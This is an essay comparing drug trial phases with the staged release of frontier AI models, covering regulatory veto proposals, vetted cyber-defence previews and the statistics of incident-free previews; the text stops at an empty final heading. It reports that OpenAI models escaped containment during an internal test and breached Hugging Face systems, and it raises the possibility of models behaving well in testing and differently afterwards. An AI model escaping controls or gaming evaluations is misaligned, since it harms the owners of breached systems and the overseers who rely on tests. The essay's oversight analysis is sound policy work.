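# Clinical trial phases as a model for the staged release of AI models

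## Clinical trial phases and AI release stages side by side

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment in people. Drug developers run trials in a set order of phases, usually giving the drug to more people in each phase than in the last. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether testing in people may begin and, years later, whether the drug may go on sale.

Companies that build frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, now also release them in steps. A company's own staff typically use a new model first, then a few chosen outsiders, then a limited set of customers, and finally anyone who accepts the terms. These steps resemble clinical trial phases, but whether they do the same job is less clear and depends on what a phase is for.

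### How a drug moves from the laboratory to patients

Researchers first test a new drug for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. Animal results can't establish how the compound will behave in a human body, so it must also be tested in people. Before that can happen, the sponsor (the company or body that runs the trials and answers for them to the regulator) must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal results, manufacturing information, a written plan for each study, and data from any earlier use in people. The agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the study start or impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops it. Holds are rare; more often the reviewers send comments meant to improve the trial.

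Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose. Between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months, although sponsors test cancer drugs in patients with that cancer. Researchers start from the animal data, adjust the dose, and record how much of the drug the body tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase II.

In Phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for several months to two years while researchers look for early signs of effect. The FDA says these studies are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial, but they add safety data and help researchers design the next trial. About a third of drugs move on to Phase III.

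In Phase III, the sponsor has to show that the drug has a benefit. The phase takes one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients. According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, these patients are a more mixed group than in earlier phases because the trial is meant to resemble the drug's eventual use, and researchers compare the drug with a placebo, existing treatments, or both. Phase III also provides most of the safety data, since a larger and longer trial is more likely to reveal side effects that are rare or slow to develop. About 25 to 30% of drugs move on. Combined with the shares for the first two phases, this means about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get past Phase III.

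Before applying to sell the drug, the sponsor needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, which include a comparison group. Getting from early development to approval can take up to ten years. After approval, studies continue in Phase IV with several thousand participants. Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases* notes that the FDA requires some of these studies and the sponsor has agreed to run others.

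### What a phase does

A phase has two functions. It limits exposure while evidence is scarce, and it makes the next exposure depend on the evidence gained.

Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one person in a thousand. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 8% in a Phase I trial of 80 people and about 95% in a Phase III trial of 3,000. Small trials are likely to miss rare harms, but sponsors still start with them because they expose few people to common harms. A harm that affects one person in five, for example, will almost certainly show up in a trial of 80 people.

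The second function is easier to lose. A company could release a product to a hundred people in January, a thousand in February and everybody in March, on a fixed schedule, without ever looking at what happened to the first hundred. This would keep early exposure low, but nobody would learn anything from the risk the early users took. The opposite mistake is to run a careful test with a strict pass mark on the whole population from the start. Drug trials avoid both mistakes. Phase I findings about dose inform the design of Phase II, Phase II data shape the plan for Phase III, and most drugs drop out along the way.

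Two tests apply to any stage in the release of an AI model: whether it keeps exposure small while the developer still knows little about the model, and whether the next stage depends on what the developer has learned. A release process can pass one test and fail the other.

### The stages of AI release

*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) proposed four trial-like phases for AI-based cybersecurity tools: a small-scale check of the design, controlled tests, large tests in a realistic network, and monitored use in which a tool that proved unsafe or ineffective could be recalled. The paper's list of medical phases differs from the FDA's because it counts expert review of the design and laboratory work, often on animals, as the first two, but the logic is the same.

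For general-purpose models, the full sequence has five stages. It starts with research testing inside the company, followed by internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for practical work. Trusted testers, who are people or organisations picked by the developer, then try the model before its wider release. A limited preview opens it to a restricted set of customers, and general availability opens it to any customer who accepts the terms. Developers freely skip, merge and rename these stages. However, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, they share a commitment to evaluate models at several points, such as during training, before deployment and after it.

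OpenAI set out three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. In research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI releases them to people and organisations more broadly. To advance, a model must pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, the measures that block or detect harmful use or behaviour. Four months before OpenAI set out these stages, some of its models had got past the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

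OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend, at the research stage. It therefore depends on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the company's three reasons for being strict this early. The models have not finished the safety training and review required for release. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger set-ups than the public gets, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI had work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

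Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox and gives it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before the move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how reliably monitors can catch its misbehaviour. Some tests probe for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act. Employees' experience using the model day to day then informs the decision on public release.

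This stage has stopped a model at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is close to the purpose of a Phase I trial, which is to find problems that earlier work missed while exposure is small, and to act on them. The evidence is OpenAI's own account, though, and it concerns one model.

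Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use. 日本時事新聞 also describes the follow-up after release, the closest step in the sequence to Phase IV, in which AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people who use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The external stage also includes two vetted-access programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists, which give stronger capabilities only to approved users. OpenAI presents them as a way to keep attackers out, and nothing implies that everyone else will get the same access later, so they look more like prescription-only medicines than a trial phase.

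OpenAI makes all of these decisions internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that ties levels of capability to required protections, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was preparing a new version of the framework. The November post keeps the same two bodies, but it says only that the group "may" review a determination.

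Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar sequence with one extra step. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and had paused the general release of new ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic therefore also treats staff use and public release as separate stages, and the word "full" suggests that partial internal use comes first. The extra step is a 14-day period right after training in which Anthropic will not use a frontier-advancing model for research on its successors. Amodei intends this to slow AI systems that improve themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, adds that safety, security and alignment work are exempt.

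The 14-day rule passes the first half of the test, at least for one kind of use, but does badly on the second. The wait ends on a set date, and in CNA's account no finding from those two weeks has to be favorable before the model can start work on its successor. A drug phase also has a typical length, but a drug doesn't move to the next phase just because that time has passed.

Anthropic's hold on general release is closer to the medical pattern, because it lasts until the filters that catch misuse improve. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and that outsiders have no way to check. Judging by the public record, the objection is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's safety reviews. The proposed remedies are at an early stage. OpenAI has signed up four outside evaluators to work with access to its internal systems, but it calls safety cases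 (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) an aspiration. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block a release.

The table sets out both sequences. The AI rows describe the general pattern, and individual companies depart from it.

| Stage | People exposed | Evidence gained | Who decides on the next step | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drugs:** laboratory and animal work | None | Toxicity and basic safety | Sponsor files the IND; FDA has 30 days to review it | Sponsor drops the compound, or FDA imposes a hold |
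| Phase I | 20 to 100 volunteers or patients | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | Sponsor, subject to an FDA hold | About 30% of drugs go no further |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of effect, more side effects | Sponsor, subject to an FDA hold | About two thirds go no further |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefit against a comparison group, rarer side effects | FDA, on the sponsor's application to sell | 70 to 75% go no further |
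| Phase IV | Several thousand in studies, besides ordinary patients | Long-term safety, best use | FDA and sponsor | New warnings, or withdrawal from sale |
| **AI models:** research testing | None, if containment holds | Capabilities, alignment, ease of monitoring | Developer | Developer retrains the model or holds it back |
| Internal deployment | Developer's staff | Behaviour in practical work | Developer | Developer pauses staff access |
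| Trusted testers | Chosen outsiders | Failures and dangerous abilities that staff missed | Developer | Developer adds safeguards or delays release |
| Limited preview | Restricted set of customers | Behaviour and misuse in customers' hands | Developer | Developer keeps access narrow |
| General availability | Any customer who accepts the terms | Rare failures, patterns of misuse across accounts | Developer | Developer bans accounts, tightens safeguards or withdraws the model |

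Internal deployment and Phase I look like counterparts, since in both a small, known group uses the product first. They differ in how much the product can affect. A Phase I volunteer takes a dose that researchers chose from animal data, and a bad reaction mostly harms only that person. A frontier model deployed internally can access source code, internal messages and the live internet from its first day outside the sandbox. A count of users understates the exposure at this stage, so the first half of the test has to cover what the model can access as well as how many people use it.

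## Who decides whether the next stage may begin

An AI developer decides for itself when a new model moves to the next stage. A drug sponsor also makes most of the decisions about its product, including whether to drop it, but at two points the FDA can overrule a sponsor that wants to continue.

The FDA has one veto before the first person takes a drug and another before the drug goes on sale. A trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's IND, but the drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. The agency therefore has to find a reason to stop a trial within that time, whereas the sponsor has to persuade the agency to allow sales. This difference fits the size of the risk, because a Phase I trial exposes a few dozen people under a written plan and the FDA can still suspend it later, while sale exposes anyone with a prescription.

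### Why a veto makes companies test more

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) worked out in *An FDA for AI?* what copying this system for frontier models would involve. They call it "approval regulation": a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a step such as releasing a product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

Many rules involve either testing or control over release, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results to the government, but release did not depend on the results. Other rules keep products off the market without requiring experiments.

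Joining the two parts changes what a company does, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would. In a made-up example, a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its product is safe and would launch at 70%, but the regulator wants 95%. A safe product passes the available test nine times in ten, and an unsafe one passes three times in ten. Without the regulator, the company can launch today, and it will pay for a test only if the bad launch it might avoid would cost it more than the test. With the regulator, it has to test, and it needs two passes, because the first raises the probability to only about 92% and the second raises it to about 97%.

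Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company usually has other products in development, and that the newest products earn the most, partly because of patents. A good reputation with the regulator can make the next approval faster and more likely, so even a profitable company has reason to behave well. This incentive would probably carry over to AI, where developers also depend on their newest models. The veto also lets the regulator influence how companies test, because they need results that the agency will accept. Most of the system's cost comes from those tests rather than from the agency's decision.

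### What approval needs in order to work

The FDA can do all this because drugs and drug companies have certain features. Carpenter and Ezell find each of these features weaker in frontier AI.

A regulator needs to know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so the results from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same thing. But a customer can fine-tune an AI model (train it further on new data) or build software around it that gives it new abilities, and either change can alter the risk. It's unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, or how far evidence about one version applies to another. There is also no agreed measure of a model's risk, and critics have said that legal definitions of high-risk models cover too many systems or too few.

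The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. Few companies train frontier models, and the rising cost of training may keep the number small. But more efficient methods, or cheap improvements to existing models, could bring in many small organisations without the staff to handle compliance. Drug companies have departments that keep records and deal with the agency, partly because regulation made them necessary. The company that deploys a model often did not build it, and may choose its own safeguards and monitoring while knowing too little about the model to test it properly. Licensed prescribers and the threat of lawsuits restrain a drug's use after it goes on sale, but the equivalent checks on AI are still new.

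Carpenter and Ezell think measuring risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for instance, has its own tests and statistics, and large trials produce enough cases to estimate how often it happens. With frontier models, people can name some harms but can't put a probability on them, and other harms haven't occurred to anyone. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Those tests can only cover scenarios that somebody has thought of, and the ones run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

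Regulators must be able to see that development and testing are happening. Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all know when a drug trial is under way, and insurers generally pay only for drugs on their lists, so a secret launch is difficult. An AI company can train and test a model internally, and much of what it learns stays inside the company. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete the studies they have committed to. New drugs approved in 2008 came with 85 study commitments, and companies had fulfilled 26 of them five years later. Bank regulators see far more, but this takes many people. As of 2022, US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners.

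Finally, the regulator has to catch anyone who evades it. Big training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators or governments may be able to detect them. Detection gets harder if smaller runs become good enough, or if developers move to countries with looser rules. A model's harms can easily cross borders, so Carpenter and Ezell think that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs.

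Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval regulation could still be met later, and write that "Nothing in this section should be construed as an impossibility result." Drug regulation itself took most of a century to develop. In 1906, the US government could inspect most drugs and remove them only after they were on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. Lighter rules on registration and reporting could give AI regulators similar experience, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms might occur before regulators gain it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, also recommends groundwork for governments to do before they apply it.

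### What the US government does now

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary government review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The same section rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

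Trump had backed away from an earlier version of the order in May because he worried it would weaken the American lead over China. That version gave the government up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory.

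The final period happens to match the 30 days of an IND, but the two reviews have little else in common. A drug sponsor must file and can't begin if the FDA imposes a hold, whereas an AI developer can skip the review. Even if a developer takes part and the reviewers find something alarming, the order gives them no power to stop the release. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The review does resemble an IND in its timing, since it comes before trusted partners get the model and not just before public release.

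Federal agencies finalised the detailed framework in August. On 10 September, more than a month after the order's 60-day deadline, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that outsiders still couldn't read it.

In practice, the government's role has been larger than the order implies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June as a limited preview, and the administration reportedly approved access customer by customer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC story, confirmed that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which companies and agencies could use the latest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Both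 accounts could be accurate, since a company may treat an official request as binding even when it has no legal force.

*White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, similarly says that the order stops short of compulsory approval but seems meant to get much the same result through voluntary participation. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such choices against companies it was in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reported. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

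If the reports about GPT-5.6 are right, the government had something like a veto without the tests that are supposed to go with it. No public rule set out which experiments OpenAI had to run or what results would let it offer the model to more customers. This loses most of the benefit that Carpenter and Ezell describe, because a company in OpenAI's position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials and much less reason to run another test.

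The accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of six technology companies also relies on voluntary measures, mainly safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump's approach as encouraging "self-policing". The companies have until 31 December to hire the external auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an independent committee that will review compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors may well find problems, but the accord leaves the release decision to the company.

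State law doesn't require developers to get approval before the next stage of a release either. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Proposals for a binding veto

Several of the field's best-known figures want stronger oversight. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in October 2026 that developers should have to prove safety the way the FDA requires drug companies to. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for an agency with the power to block releases. OpenAI called in June for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, according to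 The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Hinton's version is the most demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also faces the measurement problem, since a drug company proves its case for one disease and one group of patients, while an AI developer would have to prove the safety of a product with countless uses and some harms that nobody has defined. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has cautioned that the FDA is a blunt metaphor for AI. That criticism seems fair when "an FDA for AI" is only a slogan, but some of the bills now before Congress are specific enough to judge on their details.

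*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government a way to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

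Other proposals differ mainly in who has to act. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

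Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of stopping a model on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

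| Gate | What it stands in front of | What it takes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IND | First use in people | 30 days without a hold |
| Application to sell a drug | Sale | FDA approval |
| June 2026 executive order | Release to trusted partners | Nothing, since review is voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after major changes | NSA review and adoption of its advice, or a missed government deadline |
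| MONITOR Act | Release | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal and external deployment | Tests, government standards, and no block from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | Nothing, unless a judge halts the model |

The Gottheimer bill is the closest to an IND, and its rule on missed deadlines would keep a slow agency from halting the industry. An IND also lets a trial begin if reviewers miss their deadline, but that is tolerable because a Phase I trial is so small. Applied to a model's release, the same default could let a product reach millions of people because reviewers ran out of time.

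Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would require AI companies to hold a charter, as national banks do, and high-risk systems would still need approval before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Chartering companies would partly avoid the problem of deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear which firms would need a charter.

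The Decoder argues that compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market, so OpenAI's support for it probably reflects business interests as well as safety concerns. Libertarian writers prefer self-regulation and lawsuits to licensing. Carpenter and Ezell reply that medicine has both approval and liability law, so having one doesn't settle whether to have the other. Trump's worry that strict rules would let China take the lead is harder to dismiss. Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States but later moved towards the American standard, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken regulation. But the American and Chinese governments both regard AI as a matter of national security, which drugs were not.

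None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, whereas the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

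### Why a gate at release may come too late

Drug regulators can wait for the IND, the application to begin human trials, because a compound in a laboratory freezer doesn't do anything. Carpenter and Ezell similarly note that failed drugs sit on the shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and repurpose them. But someone could steal an unreleased AI model's weights (the parameters that make it work), and staff may already be giving the model access to the company's own systems. A veto that applies only at public release would leave this whole period to the developer's judgement, like requiring FDA approval to sell a drug but no IND to test it on people.

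The breach at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence for this objection, since it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It therefore apparently would not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

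An AI equivalent of the IND would most naturally apply before internal deployment. OpenAI already conducts its own safety review at that point, and the SAFE AI Act would add outside evaluators. But the Hugging Face breach happened earlier, during research testing, so a gate before staff use would have come too late. For that stage, a more useful medical comparison may be the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which apply before there is any product to approve. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether governments should require approval for large training runs or for operating the data centres behind them. The SAFE AI Act would go some way towards this by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

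Some arguments against moving the gate earlier are practical. Developers test versions of models that they never release, and a month's review of each would slow safety research and other work. Enforcement is also hardest before release, because training runs and staff trials aren't public. A regulator would need people or reliable records inside the company to know that a gate had been reached, which is one reason for the interest in embedded evaluators. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

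## How each sequence widens the group exposed

A sponsor or developer that is allowed to start the next stage still has to choose who takes part and how many people to include. Those choices limit what anyone can learn from the stage.

### How a trial enlarges its group

Every trial has written rules for who may join. They usually set an age range, a diagnosis, and limits on other illnesses and medicines. Early trials often exclude pregnant women and people with weak kidneys or livers. Strict rules protect people who might react badly, and they make the results easier to interpret because the participants are similar. But the results then apply mainly to people like those participants.

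The group starts to grow within Phase I. In the "3+3" design, which is common for cancer drugs, researchers give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and if two or more react, the researchers go no higher. The time between participants matters too. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men the antibody TGN1412 a few minutes apart, and all six ended up in intensive care with failing organs. The experts who reviewed the trial for the British government recommended treating one person first and waiting before treating the next.

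By Phase III the group is larger and more varied, partly because looser entry rules let in older people and people who take other medicines. The variety matters because some harms affect only a minority of patients. If 5% of 3,000 patients have kidney disease, researchers can observe the drug's effect on damaged kidneys in only 150 people.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that n people take a drug and nobody suffers a particular harm. If each person's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: no events in n independent cases puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, at least one case would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule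 well known among doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

A Phase I trial of 80 people could show no cases of a harm that affects nearly 4% of patients. If a Phase III trial of 3,000 also shows none, the upper limit on the harm's rate falls to one in 1,000 if everybody takes the drug, but only to two in 1,000 if half take a placebo. For the 150 patients with kidney disease, the limit is 2% at best. ICH E1, the international guideline on drugs taken for years for conditions that aren't life-threatening, applies the same reasoning. It accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year as part of the safety data, and notes that if none of them has a serious side effect, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3%.

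The same arithmetic works for an AI preview. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 100 partner companies, each runs 1,000 tasks, and nobody reports a serious event, such as the model deleting a customer's records or breaking into a system without permission. With no serious events reported in 100,000 tasks, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 100,000. If customers run 10 million tasks a day after release, there could still be up to 300 serious events a day at that rate.

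The true number could be zero, because the bound is only an upper limit. A preview of this size can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 300 times a day. The developer would need 30 million tasks without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

Even 300 is too optimistic, because the tasks aren't independent. One partner's tasks tend to involve the same software, staff and kinds of request, so the thousandth task adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per partner and r measures how alike one partner's tasks are, from 0 (no more alike than tasks from different partners) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same information.

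With m = 1,000 and r = 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so the 100,000 tasks provide only as much information as about 9,100 independent ones. The bound rises to about 3,300 events a day.

| Preview, with no serious events | Total tasks | Worth in independent tasks | Upper bound at 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 partners, 1,000 tasks each, all independent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300 events |
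| 100 partners, 1,000 tasks each, r = 0.01 | 100,000 | 9,100 | 3,300 events |
| 100 partners, 10,000 tasks each, r = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 3,000 events |
| 1,000 partners, 100 tasks each, r = 0.01 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 600 events |

Ten times as much work from the same partners barely lowers the bound, whereas spreading the original 100,000 tasks over ten times as many partners cuts it by more than 80%. The number of partners in a preview is therefore more useful for a developer to report than the total volume of use.

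The correction is rough because a preview with no events offers no way to estimate r for those events. The value 0.01 is a guess, and at r = 0.1 the bound would be about 30,000 events a day. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every serious event. Trial staff ask participants about their health at scheduled visits and record the answers, but a company that uses an AI model may not discover for months that the model put a security hole in its code.

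### People who search for a weakness

The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. This is roughly true of accidents in ordinary work, but not when people are trying to make the model fail.

Suppose that one request in a billion happens to be worded in a way that gets past a model's safeguards. The preview partners would almost certainly never send one, and even at 10 million ordinary tasks a day it would happen about once in 100 days. But an attacker can adjust his wording after each answer and try again. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it and pass it on to others. The same model's safeguards would then fail on nearly all of his requests instead of one in a billion.

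Most side effects don't behave like this, because nobody is trying to cause them. Antibiotics are a partial exception because the bacteria that survive treatment multiply, so resistance can spread as more people take the drug. Some people also misuse drugs on purpose, and researchers don't rely on ordinary patients to find out how. For a drug that acts on the brain and might be addictive, the FDA may expect a human abuse potential study, in which experienced recreational drug users take the new drug, a placebo and a drug known to be abused, and say how much they like each one.

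Red-teaming, the closest AI equivalent, gives a different kind of evidence from a preview. If 20 skilled testers fail to break a model in a combined 500 hours, the developer has learned something about attackers with similar skill and patience, but it can't calculate a rate per task from that result. The result also becomes weaker evidence over time, because attackers keep working after release. A thousand people spending an hour each put in twice as many hours as the testers.

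### Who gets an AI model first

Drug trials soon move to the kind of people who will eventually take the drug. A diabetes drug, for example, is tested in people with diabetes to learn how they respond. AI developers now often begin their previews with users they trust, especially people who defend computer systems against attack. These users may be a good sample of the people a developer wants to help, but they are the least like the people it fears will misuse the model.

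Google's Fairwind programme, for example, grew out of a smaller pilot. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) said it would at first offer 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. Flynn (2026) announced Fairwind on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* and reported that it had more than 650 partners. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google first admitted government agencies, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms.

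Trial entry rules mostly screen out people whom the drug might harm, while those of Google's Fairwind Program screen out people who might use the model to harm others. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may use the models only for defence and research, and may give the cyber model only to their own security teams. They must track which employees use it and can't share or resell access.

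Hindustan Times reported in late October that Fairwind had 650 partners, including the consulting firm Accenture and the security company CrowdStrike. That is the whole programme, and only a select group of cybersecurity experts got Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the first week. Even if all 650 partners had run 1,000 clean tasks each, the bound with r = 0.01 would be about 500 serious events a day at the volume in the worked example. The bound would cover only accidents in security work, not attacks or the many other things the public does with a model.

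OpenAI's Daybreak programme also vets its users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the system that screens cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and that in November OpenAI offered a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers first.

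Some of these users are very large. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in a month. Because of the design effect, that much work from one organisation adds far less to a safety estimate than its volume suggests.

Vetted users may also be testing a different product from the one the public will get. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an earlier model that Google gave to selected Fairwind members without its usual guardrails. In OpenAI's own test, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the Red model in August, carried out 95% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the general model it was built on carried out 1.5%. Defenders who use an unguarded version can learn what the model can do, but not how often the public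 version's safeguards would fail, because those safeguards are switched off. A drug company would have a similar problem if it tested one formulation and sold another, and regulators would ask for evidence that the two behave alike in the body.

Neither company offers these programmes mainly to measure risk. Google DeepMind says the purpose is to give defenders an early advantage, so they can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. That is a good reason to give defenders access first. It becomes a problem only when a developer treats a preview with few incidents among defenders as evidence that a public release will also have few.

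To get a more representative sample, a developer could give the model to a random 1% of its ordinary customers. The rule of three would then apply fairly well to everyday accidents. But a random 1% would probably include some attackers, so the most informative early group is also a risky one for a model with dangerous cyber abilities. This may be why developers rely on vetted users to find accidents and on red-teaming to study deliberate misuse.

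### Staged release since GPT-2

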